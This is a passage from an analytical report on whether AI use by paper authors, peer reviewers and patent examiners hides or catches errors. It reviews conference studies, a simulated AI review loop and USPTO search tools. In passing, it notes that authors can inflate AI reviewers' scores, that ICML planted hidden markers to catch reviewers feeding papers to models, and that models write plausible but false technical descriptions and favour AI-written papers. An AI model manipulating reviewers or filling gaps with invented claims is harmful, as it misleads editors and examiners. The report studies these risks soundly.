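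Gehrunger's preferred explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Colleagues have privately described doing this, and over a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. Such checks can be accurate. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI examine a few dozen published papers for *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* It flagged mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. This result doesn't show whether the AI missed mistakes in the other papers.

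Another explanation Gehrunger considers is that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. This would fit the evidence that models too readily accept their own wrong answers. It would also fit a small audit in *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a system that writes and checks papers. People who audited five of the finished papers found almost no wrong numbers. The errors they found were mostly claims broader than the experiments behind them, such as a statement about "linear classifiers" in a study that had run only one. Those papers reported machine learning experiments, though, and the result may not carry over to theorems, because a search for counterexamples should expose a theorem that is too broad.

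The MathArena figures can't separate the two explanations, because the share of papers with a detected error is a product:

share flagged = share with an error × share of those errors that the model detects

The share of papers flagged for a major error fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Authors may have removed three-quarters of the errors while the model's detection rate stayed the same, or errors may be as common as before and the model now detects only a quarter as many. The error rate and the detection rate could also each have halved.

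Even if authors are removing errors, the fall probably exaggerates the improvement. In the invented example of 100 defects, the reviewer's tool found 88% fewer defects after the submitter used the same kind of tool, but only 74% of the defects were gone. GPT-6.1 Sol's results would exaggerate the improvement in the same way if authors had used it, or a similar model, to clean their papers.

There are other possibilities. The later papers may come from different branches of mathematics, where counterexamples are harder to construct. The model's training data might also have included corrections to some of the older papers. The search could only reveal false theorems, so it would miss a true theorem with an invalid proof in either period.

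Checking both groups by another method would be the most direct way to tell the explanations apart. Specialists could take a random sample of papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found no errors and check the proofs without knowing when the authors posted them. Researchers could also translate some of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If authors have been removing errors, the later papers should contain fewer errors in total, counting both those the model flagged and those it missed. If errors are as common as before but the model flags fewer of them, the model is less able to detect the errors in the later papers.

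An experiment could directly test the model's ability to detect errors by planting comparable false theorems in human-written and AI-written papers and comparing its detection rates. Authors could also help by keeping the draft from before their AI check. Comparing that draft with the posted version would show how many errors the check removed, and a specialist's reading of the posted version would show which errors remained.

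## Peer review when authors and reviewers both use AI

Conferences and journals hold thousands of real reviews in which the author, the reviewer or both used AI. Nobody knows how many defects the reviewed papers contained, unlike in the tests with planted errors, so researchers try to infer what reviewers noticed from scores, decisions and the text of reviews. They also rarely know who used AI, so most estimate it from the writing.

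### Scores for each combination of author and reviewer

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 paper–review pairs from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their main comparison uses ICLR because it makes rejected papers public, while the other two conferences mostly show accepted papers.

To detect AI text, they relied on the fact that models use some words more often than people do. Their method treats a document as a mixture of human and model text and finds the share of model text, α, that best fits its vocabulary. It does so by maximising

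Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

over the sentences x of the document, where P(x) is the probability of the sentence in human writing and Q(x) its probability in model writing. Sharma and colleagues counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if α was above 15%, and as human otherwise. At the most recent ICLR in their data, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews were AI-assisted by this measure.

These are the average ratings at ICLR, on a scale from 1 to 10:

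| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher ratings whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. That looks like favouritism, and the difference hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues adjusted for the papers' research areas.

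However, the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews may have differed from those that received human reviews. To remove such differences, Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher than human reviews for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human papers, so the extra gain for AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 to 0.10.

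The remaining gap has a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for ruling out chance. The test was also one-tailed, so it covered only a difference in favour of AI-assisted papers. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value. Most of the apparent favouritism came from differences between papers, and the rest might be chance.

### Leniency toward weak papers

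Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient to weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating to measure the paper's quality. When that rating was 3 or lower, scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the remaining human reviews. The difference nearly disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers benefit more from this leniency because more of them are weak.

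A rough calculation supports this explanation for the last 0.10 points. In the same-paper comparison, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the human papers. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, AI-assisted papers gain about 0.11 points more on average than human papers. But this kind of leniency should affect both comparisons equally, so it can't explain why the first estimate was as high as 0.38. Other differences must account for that. For example, the AI-assisted papers that happened to get AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that didn't.

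The data do not rule out some favouritism as well. Sharma and colleagues estimated the extra gain for AI-assisted papers in each of four quality groups, comparing both different papers and reviews of the same paper.

| Rating in the review set aside | AI-assisted papers in the same-paper comparison | Extra gain across papers | Extra gain within the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | about 0.1 | +0.04 |
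| 5 | 66 | about 0.5 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | about 0.5 | −0.09 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | about 0.2 | +0.37 |

The two methods disagree most in the middle range, where a slightly higher score is most likely to change the decision. The estimates across papers are positive and statistically significant there, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they suggest favouritism. Those estimates have the same weakness as the original 0.38, so the same-paper figures are more trustworthy, but the same-paper figures depend on very few AI-assisted papers. If the difference between two reviews varies by about 1.8 points from paper to paper, which is a guess from the spread of the ratings, the standard error with 66 papers would be about 0.2 points, and a real bias of 0.3 could easily go undetected.

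Sharma and colleagues also found no significant favouritism among accepted papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ratings partly determine which papers are accepted. A weak paper accepted because of a generous review would look like any other accepted paper with good scores.

The detector is another limitation. Its sample of model writing came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so it may miss text from Claude or Gemini, or text that a person has edited. These errors mix the groups, which usually makes a real difference between them look smaller. The papers it does flag are also more likely to come from authors who left the model's wording unchanged and who may have been careless in other ways.

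Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers with no human involved. It rated almost every paper 6 or 7, however good or bad the human reviewers thought it was. Human reviewers who used AI distinguished much better between strong and weak papers, so they can't simply have been copying scores from a model like this. GPT-4o's ratings are now of historical interest, since newer models differ widely in how harsh they are.

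*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data on real reviews. The researchers tested how well average review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They used a detector to infer which reviews were AI-generated. The comparison also favours the human scores, because area chairs consider them when making decisions and because most papers had more human reviews to average. The researchers also warn that authors can deliberately inflate AI reviewers' scores without improving the science.

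None of these numbers measures how many defects reviewers missed. A referee can list every flaw in a paper and still give it a 6, or give it a 3 for lack of novelty and overlook a false theorem. The nearest measure in Sharma and colleagues' data is a separate soundness score, which was 0.09 points higher in AI-assisted reviews of human papers and 0.25 points higher in AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers. The reviewers may have noticed fewer errors, but these are raw averages across different papers, and the differences could shrink in a same-paper comparison, as they did for overall ratings.

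### AI-assisted final recommendations

The area chair weighs the reviews in a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Sharma and colleagues classed about 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 as AI-assisted. Among papers in the same research area with the same average score and the same amount of reviewer disagreement, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that is equivalent to a 55% chance.

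AI may not have made the chairs more generous. When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews of 230 papers from the same reviews, it accepted only 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%. Chairs may prefer to write rejections themselves, because these need detailed arguments, and use a model for acceptances, which mostly summarise what the reviewers liked. In that case they would decide before using the AI. If a chair instead lets a model summarise the reviews before deciding, the chair could overlook one referee's report of a serious error among the praise. The data can't distinguish these two ways of working.

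### A simulation with AI authors and AI reviewers

Few papers at real conferences are entirely machine-written, so *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with many such papers. The study used 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a matching paper for each from its keywords. Other models then played the three referees, the author who replies to them and the area chair. A paper needed an average score of 6 to be accepted. The current version of the study uses reviewer models from 2026, much newer than the models that wrote the papers.

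| Reviewer model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers preferred the AI-written papers, including the two reviewers from companies that had no part in writing them. Style may be part of the reason, since human-written papers also scored higher after a model polished the language without changing the reported results.

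Human judges disagreed with the models' scores. Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which those scores most favoured the AI paper and showed them to 13 people with graduate training in computer science. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

The judgments split 17 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the pairs with the largest gaps also exaggerates the disagreement, because some of those gaps will have been flukes that a second round of AI reviews would not repeat. The human check is a good reason to doubt the models' strongest preferences, but it doesn't show how people would have judged the other 85 pairs.

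The results in the AI-written papers were also made up. DeepSeek had predicted them without running the experiments, and the researchers had limited the predicted improvements to the size of those in the matching human paper. Each reviewer model accepted more than half of these papers. A more skilled reviewer might not have done much better, since made-up results can be consistent with the rest of a paper. A reviewer would need the data or the code to detect them.

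In the simulation, some objections also disappeared from the AI reviews of revised papers without having been dealt with. A model used the first AI reviews to revise papers that scored too low, and average scores rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points. For 22 revised papers, annotators looked at objections that appeared in the first AI reviews but not in the second, leaving out those that rewriting could not have fixed, such as requests for new experiments. The revisions had dealt with 81 of the remaining 174.

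Those 81 objections are evidence that AI on both sides can improve a paper. But the other 93 disappeared from the reviews although the problems were still in the paper, and an editor who read only the second round would assume the authors had solved them. Some of the 93 may have been mistaken objections. Models also raise different points from one run to the next, so a second review of the unrevised paper might have dropped some of them too. An editor can guard against this by checking the revised paper against the first list of objections instead of relying on a new review.

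### A journal with more submissions and narrower reviews

Unlike conference data, the data Gartenberg and colleagues used include the decisions of editors who screen submissions before any referee sees them. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and those with AI text accounted for nearly all of the increase. Outcomes differed greatly with the estimated share of AI text in the abstract.

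| AI text in the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably didn't know which submissions contained AI text, so they seem to have been reacting to the quality of the work. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same authors, the amount of AI text no longer had a significant effect on the decision. The table may therefore reflect who submits heavily AI-written papers more than what AI does to a given author's work. This explanation also fits the ICLR data, in which AI-assisted papers were more common among weak papers.

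Gartenberg and colleagues counted words related to theory, data and other topics in peer reviews. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each referee's usual emphasis. Reviews with more AI text contained more about theory and less about data. This shift is bad for error detection, since many serious defects are in the data. But word counts are only a rough guide, because a referee can expose a fatal flaw in the data in one sentence.

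AI text in the reviews had no detectable link to whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors probably ignored the AI-written reviews or relied more on the other referees. If so, people made up for weaker reviews by doing extra work. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. A journal that could not recruit so many volunteers might see a different result.

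The team, which inferred AI use on both sides with a detector, did not test whether AI-assisted reviews treated AI-assisted submissions differently.

### Reviews of the same paper are becoming more alike

An editor asks several referees for a review partly because each may notice something the others miss. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured whether they still do. A model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems raised in each review and then grouped those that several reviews of the same paper had in common. The overlap of two reviews is

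overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter list

If one referee raises five problems, another raises eight, and one problem is on both lists, the overlap is 20%.

At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. Each review raised about as many problems as before (7.3, compared with 7.2), but the number of different problems raised by three reviews together fell by about 5%, from 19.9 to 19.0. The number of new problems that a third review added to the other two fell by 11%, from 6.12 to 5.46. This second drop matters more to an editor deciding whether a third review is worth requesting.

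Gusev used a detector to infer which referees had used AI. In ICLR papers from these two years that had at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews overlapped with each other by 4.5 percentage points more than the unflagged ones did. Similar wording explains little of this, because when a model rewrote old human reviews from outlines of their points, their overlap rose by only 0.9 points.

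The overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so AI-written reviews are not the whole explanation either. Gusev speculates that some of those referees took their points from a model and put them in their own words. Estimates of how common AI text is also vary by detector. The one Gusev mainly used flagged 63% of the 2027 reviews, and another flagged 17%.

A change to ICLR's review form may also have contributed. ICLR asked reviewers for a paper's "weaknesses" in 2026 and for its "critical weaknesses" in 2027. Reviewers who focus on the most serious problems are more likely to name the same ones. The change can't be the only cause, because overlap had already risen at ICLR the year before, when the form stayed the same, and it also rose at two other conferences, though by much less.

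Authors' use of AI may also matter. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, and complaints about typing errors from 6% to 1%. If authors now have a model correct their prose, referees have fewer small, scattered faults to find and will more often agree on the large ones. This improvement in the papers would look like a loss of independence among referees. Models may also give less weight to typing errors when they review. Gusev did not measure AI use in the papers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

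More overlap between reviews does not by itself mean more missed defects. If two referees both report that a theorem is false, their reviews overlap heavily, and the editor is more likely to believe them. Gusev also did not check whether the criticisms were correct. The decline in new problems per review is a warning sign, but it does no harm if the missing criticisms were mostly trivial or wrong.

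### Invented references at ICLR

A reference to a paper that does not exist is one of the few defects that anyone can confirm without judging the research, and authors' AI tools often create such references. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) reminded authors and reviewers that they had to disclose any use of LLMs and were responsible for the output, including invented references.

For the 2026 conference, the program chairs checked every flagged reference by hand. According to ICLR (2026), at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. The chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference, but allowed authors to appeal. These rejections partly explain why the conference rejected more papers than usual on formal grounds.

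Reviews had been public for about a week when ICLR announced its measures, so several referees had probably read many of these papers before the chairs rejected them. Some referees evidently didn't look up the references, since otherwise the separate check would have found little. This is understandable, because a paper can have 60 references, and a referee who sees familiar authors and a plausible title has little reason to search for the cited paper.

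We can't tell from the rejections how many referees missed an invented reference or whether those referees had used AI. A referee who only reads the paper can miss one as easily as a referee who asks a model for a critique. A useful study would compare referees with and without AI on the same papers containing invented references.

### ICML 2026's two sets of rules

ICML banned LLMs entirely for some reviewers and applied a permissive policy to others, in an attempt to match papers with reviewers by authors' and reviewers' preferences about AI. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or draft the criticism. Authors could insist on the ban or accept either policy, and reviewers stated which they preferred. Kim and colleagues report that authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of papers, while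 only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it.

Sharma and colleagues feared that this arrangement would pair AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviewers and let in more weak papers. But authors chose only the rules for their reviewers and did not declare whether they had written the paper with AI. An author who used a model for the whole draft could still require reviewers not to use one.

The organisers built a randomised trial into the process, which makes it stronger evidence about reviewers than any of the comparisons above. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 10% to the ban at random. The ban made almost no difference:

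| | Ban on LLMs | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, when the rules allowed LLMs. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference, so some of the reviews may have seemed better because they were longer.

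In a second part of the trial, the organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two policies. On 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07. Allowing limited AI use did not make reviewers much more lenient overall.

The trial is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, a detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of about 13 percentage points. If the rules changed the behaviour of only 13% of reviewers, the result is consistent with AI use shifting their scores by up to about half a point. In the organisers' survey, reported LLM use differed by 69 percentage points between the policies, which would limit the shift to about a tenth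 of a point.

Reviewers broke the permissive policy too. Of those surveyed under it, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having a model identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. One respondent admitted that a model may sometimes have influenced their final judgment, which is how automation bias might seem to a reviewer experiencing it.

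The organisers could enforce only part of the ban. They put a hidden marker in each paper that would show up in a review if the reviewer had given the file to a model, and this flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that ICML had rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers with their own submissions had broken the rules. Since more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, most violations probably went unnoticed.

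Kim and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers missed under either policy. Equal scores could hide a difference in either direction, for example if reviewers with AI found more wrong equations but overlooked more weak experiments. They also did not separate the results by whether the authors had used AI. A future conference could measure missed errors by checking which reviewers had reported the errors later found in accepted papers, and could separate the results by asking authors to declare their AI use.

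## Patent examination with AI-drafted applications and AI search

Referees mostly judge the submission itself, but patent examiners also have to search for earlier documents showing that the invention is not new. A well-written application can therefore have a fatal defect that even careful reading would not reveal. Applicants and examiners now both use AI to search for such documents.

### What an examiner has to decide

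A patent allows its owner to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for up to 20 years. The claims, which are the sentences that define the invention, set the limits of that right. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, lists four tests that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) apply:

1. Eligibility: the claim must not cover a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea.
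2. Novelty: nobody has already disclosed the same invention.
3. Non-obviousness: the invention is more than an obvious extension of what came before.
4. Disclosure: the description is clear and complete enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention.

Examiners test an application for novelty and non-obviousness against the prior art, meaning earlier patents, patent applications, scientific articles and other technical literature. An examiner who misses the decisive document will grant a patent that can hinder competitors until somebody pays to challenge it.

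Examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and the search can take half of that. The allowance varies with the technology and the examiner's seniority. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communication. Most of this time is credited for the first decision, and applicants often respond to a rejection by rewriting their claims. One examiner told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that this left four hours to deal with an entirely new set of claims. GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, and in most of them examiners said they often did not complete a thorough search.

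### What applicants do with AI

Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, examined whether AI can write a description that an examiner would accept. They used two patent-drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, and the general model ChatGPT-4o to describe four fluid dynamics technologies. Two existed and were well documented, while the other two were hypothetical and nobody knew how to make them work.

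Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results of using AI tools to write patent descriptions for existing and hypothetical technologies. The descriptions of existing technologies generally had enough detail for a skilled researcher to replicate the invention, although they also contained some false or misleading statements. No tool found a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, but the tools still wrote credible-looking descriptions of them.

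Fang, a former patent examiner, thinks both kinds of description would often satisfy examiners under current practice. The study did not test this informed opinion by having working examiners decide on the applications. It also covered only four technologies in one field and used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model might be more likely to respond that it has no solution, or it might write a more convincing false one.

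If the opinion is right, a drafting tool can hide a defect instead of removing it. When inventors don't know how to make something work, their own descriptions are likely to have a gap there, which an examiner can ask about. A model fills the gap with plausible text. Examiners can easily miss this because they often give disclosure less attention than novelty and obviousness.

The error can also spread to other applications. An AI-written description becomes prior art once an office publishes it. Ouellette and colleagues warn that examiners may then reject a later inventor's working version because the earlier description seems to disclose it, even though it never explained how to build it.

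Many more people now seem to be filing without a lawyer. In *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated 'Slopplications'?* (2025), an article on the blog Patentology, Mark Summerfield counted 2,563 provisional applications in Australia that applicants had filed themselves from January to October 2025, compared with 993 in the same months of 2024. These outnumbered attorneys' filings for the first time in at least 30 years. Attorneys filed almost as many as before, and 1,587 of the self-filed applications came from individuals who had not appeared on any application since 2010. AI may therefore be bringing in new applicants more than replacing lawyers.

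Summerfield could think of no plausible explanation for the jump except cheap generative AI. But the jump began two years after ChatGPT's release, so this explanation works only if the tools also became much better or more familiar around 2025. Filing counts can't show which applicants used AI, whether they used it to write the application or to come up with the invention, or whether their applications have more defects than earlier ones.

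They are also a poor measure of how many defects reach examiners. A provisional application secures an early filing date, and the office does not examine it unless the applicant follows up with a full application. When Summerfield checked in 2017, over 90% of self-filed provisionals had led to nothing further. Self-filed full applications rose from 373 to 559 but made up only about 2.5% of all full applications in Australia.

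### The examiner's search tool

US examiners have had an AI tool called Similarity Search since 2022. It takes the text and classification codes of an application and returns a list of similar patent documents from the US and abroad. Examiners can mark words or passages to give them more weight. The October 2025 memorandum by Hanlon that made the search compulsory also required examiners to put the query and its results on file. This record shows which documents the tool returned, but not which ones the examiner opened. Because the tool covers only patent documents, it can't find an invention disclosed only in a journal article.

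Many examiners have been unhappy with the tool. In *Bureaucratic Backchannel* (2025), Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues analysed 134 threads about AI on a Reddit forum for patent examiners. Users described the similarity tools as unreliable for finding relevant prior art, and some said they rarely used them. Anyone can post on the forum, and discontented examiners may post more than satisfied ones. The same caution applies to a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* (2025), in which a self-described examiner said that Google Patents gives results twice as good.

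The USPTO's own surveys are better evidence because they go to a random sample of more than 700 examiners. GAO reports that respondents in 2023 said the AI tools were not yet useful and made examination take longer. In early 2024, 46% of respondents were dissatisfied with the prior art search tools in general. These surveys predate the compulsory searches, and the tool may have improved since.

By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the AI features, but GAO found that the USPTO had not assessed whether the features helped them find better prior art. More recently, the USPTO reported that examiners finish with fewer searches, but this doesn't show that they find better prior art, since they may be giving up sooner.

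An examiner who has to run Similarity Search but distrusts it will probably search in other ways too. The extra searching takes time, but it provides a different kind of check for errors.

### Search results for applicants

In October 2025 the USPTO began offering AI search results to applicants as well, through its ASAP! pilot. Under the rules in USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), participants received a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, before an examiner took up the case. They could then rewrite the claims, postpone examination, abandon the application and recover some of the fees, or do nothing.

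By 16 April 2026, the office had received only 169 petitions for the pilot's 3,200 places and granted 76, even though it had already waived the $450 fee, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda*. The office then extended the deadline to 1 June to gather more information about whether the pilot was effective (USPTO, 2026), and has since closed it to new petitions. One attorney who received a list judged three of the ten documents marginally relevant and the other seven far from relevant. One complaint isn't enough to judge the lists in general, but the low uptake suggests that most applicants did not expect much from them.

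### When both sides search with similar tools

The pilot was far too small to affect patent quality overall, but applicants can also run AI searches of their own. If they use the results to rewrite their claims, the examiner's search may become much less useful. An invented example shows how this could happen:

1. An applicant claims a cycling jacket with an airbag that inflates when a sensor detects a fall. An AI search returns ten documents, and several describe jackets like this.
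2. The applicant rewrites the claim. The sensor is now in the pedals and triggers the airbag when both feet come off at speed. None of the ten documents mentions such a sensor.
3. The examiner runs a similar search. The new claim is a small part of a long application, so the tool returns mostly the same documents, and none of them discloses the new version.
4. An old patent on ski equipment describes a sensor in the bindings that inflates a "protective garment" when both boots come loose. Together with the jackets, it would make the new claim obvious. But it uses different words and belongs to a different class, so both tools rank it low. The examiner never sees it and grants the patent.

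This prediction is based on how the tools work, and the two GAO reports, the Stanford study and the USPTO's notice about the pilot do not test it. The notice says the office will look at how applicants respond to the lists and whether it could produce them on a larger scale, but it doesn't mention counting the prior art that examiners miss.

There is some reason to expect the two searches to miss the same documents. The pilot's tool takes the same kinds of input as Similarity Search, although the USPTO does not state that they are the same tool. Its models learned from patent texts, classifications, human ratings of similarity and citations between documents. If examiners and applicants have rarely cited a document, the models have had fewer chances to learn what it is relevant to, so the tool could repeat past oversights. A commercial search tool may have learned from much of the same public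 data.

But the examiner can do things the tool can't. In the example, an examiner might suspect that other sports have the same problem and search for ski equipment directly. They might also decide that moving a sensor from a jacket to a pedal is obvious even without the ski patent. The prediction will come true only if the examiner relies heavily on the tool's list.

Suppose that each of 100 applications has a claim that an earlier document would defeat. The AI search puts that document in its top ten in 70 cases. In the other 30, examiners who also search by other means find it 40% of the time. Suppose also that applicants' and examiners' tools return the same list, and that applicants who see a damaging document always narrow their claims properly.

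| Situation | Bad claims the applicant narrows | Found with the examiner's tool | Found by the examiner's own search | Bad claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examiner uses AI search | 0 | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Both use it, and the examiner's own search is as good as before | 70 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Both use it, and the examiner's own search finds only 20% | 70 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Both use it, and the examiner's own search finds 60% | 70 | 0 | 18 | 12 |

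In the second row the examiner's tool finds nothing against the claim, but the office grants no more bad claims than in the first row because the applicant dealt with the same 70 documents earlier. The outcome gets worse only if examiners take a harmless-looking list as a sign that the claim is sound and cut back their own search. If they instead use the time saved on easy rejections to search further, the outcome improves.

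### The case for early search results

Supporters of early search results think the results will improve patents. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the AI search may find documents an examiner would have missed, and that a patent that takes account of them will be stronger. This is plausible, because applicants know their inventions better than anyone, and those who want a patent that will survive in court have good reason to read ten documents closely. Applicants who mainly want a broad patent to scare off competitors have less reason to do so.

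How examiners spend their time provides a better argument. Examiners told GAO that some applicants begin with very broad claims and rewrite them heavily after the first rejection, when the examiner has only a few hours left for the case. If applicants saw the closest prior art at the start, more of them might narrow their claims before the first decision. The examiner could then spend most of the allotted time on claims that might end up in the patent, which would favour the last row of the table.

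Applicants also have to tell the office about relevant documents they know of, so an applicant's search could point the examiner to new documents. In practice, the lists they submit may make little difference. In a small USPTO test in 2024, one group of examiners read the applicant's list only after deciding on the application. In preliminary results, about 93% of them did not change their decision. The listed documents may have added nothing, or the examiners may have been reluctant to revise a decision they had just made.

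Long lists are also a problem. In an earlier part of the same test, examiners spent less than an hour on about 29% of the lists that had more than 100 documents, an average of under 36 seconds per document. AI search makes such lists easier to compile, so a decisive document could be in the file but go unread.

The lists also can't include a document that neither side's tool has found, but an examiner may already know of it. According to Mondaq's *USPTO's Automated Search Pilot Program*, a practitioner's commentary, examiners who have worked in one field for many years build personal collections of important prior art, often through intuition and hard work. An AI system that looks for similar text may overlook these documents. In the cycling example, an examiner who once handled ski bindings might remember the old patent.

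### Workload and the plan for AI agents

Examiners need time to use that knowledge, and the office has to keep those who have it. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, gives reasons to worry about both. The backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025, and the USPTO wants to reduce it to under 599,000. It has increased the number of applications examiners must handle, reduced their training and expanded the use of AI search. By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, but applicants were waiting 11% longer for a final decision than in January 2025.

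The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031 unless that share falls. Examiners, former officials, the examiners' union and others warned GAO that the heavier workload and reduced training could lower the quality of examination. They know the work well, though the union also has an interest in lower quotas. Their warnings are predictions and do not measure how many more bad patents the office has granted.

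The warning fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people with less time to decide relied more on the AI's suggestion. Similarity Search is compulsory, so examiners can't skip it to save time. It is easier to drop the additional searches that could catch what the tool misses. If experienced examiners leave, the patent office may also lose their personal collections of prior art.

The USPTO hopes more AI will relieve the pressure. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an April webinar, reports that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, although some supervisors were testing an approved tool. The office planned small pilots in which AI would interpret claims, summarise inventions and match each part of a claim to passages in earlier documents. Six months later, Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner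 workloads* (2026) reported a plan to give examiners AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said agents could shorten review to one year.

At the webinar, officials promised that examiners would still make their own decisions and that every AI suggestion would be traceable to a source. Traceable sources should help prevent commission errors. If the tool cites an earlier patent as describing a pedal sensor, the examiner can open the cited passage to check. Traceable sources do much less to prevent omission errors, because the examiner has no citation to check for a document the tool never retrieved.

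Some of the planned tools would also look for gaps in an application's description. They could catch some of the false explanations that drafting tools write to fill those gaps, and overworked examiners might welcome the help. But a checking model similar to the one that wrote a false explanation may fail to flag it.

The USPTO says it will expand the tools only if there is clear evidence that they improve quality. Its proposed measures include time saved, the clarity of first decisions, examiners' satisfaction and changes in how often applicants ask for further examination after a final rejection. A missed document could make several of these figures look better, because an examiner who finds nothing against a claim can grant it quickly and the applicant has no rejection to contest. To learn whether the tools cause examiners to miss more prior art, the USPTO would have to repeat the prior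 art search for a sample of granted patents, using people and methods that don't depend on the tools' ranking.

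## How quality audits can fail to count missed errors

Organisations seldom repeat a review that found no errors, because nobody has a reason to look again. If a referee wrongly reports that a proof is invalid, the author will object and the editor can have the proof checked, but an author whose flawed proof is accepted has no reason to complain. An organisation therefore learns about many of its false alarms through ordinary work, but to count its misses it has to pay someone to recheck documents that appear correct.

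A low error count is also ambiguous. If checkers report errors in 18 of 100 decisions, they may have found every error, or 36 decisions may have contained errors and the checkers missed half of them.

### Clean verdicts at the US patent office

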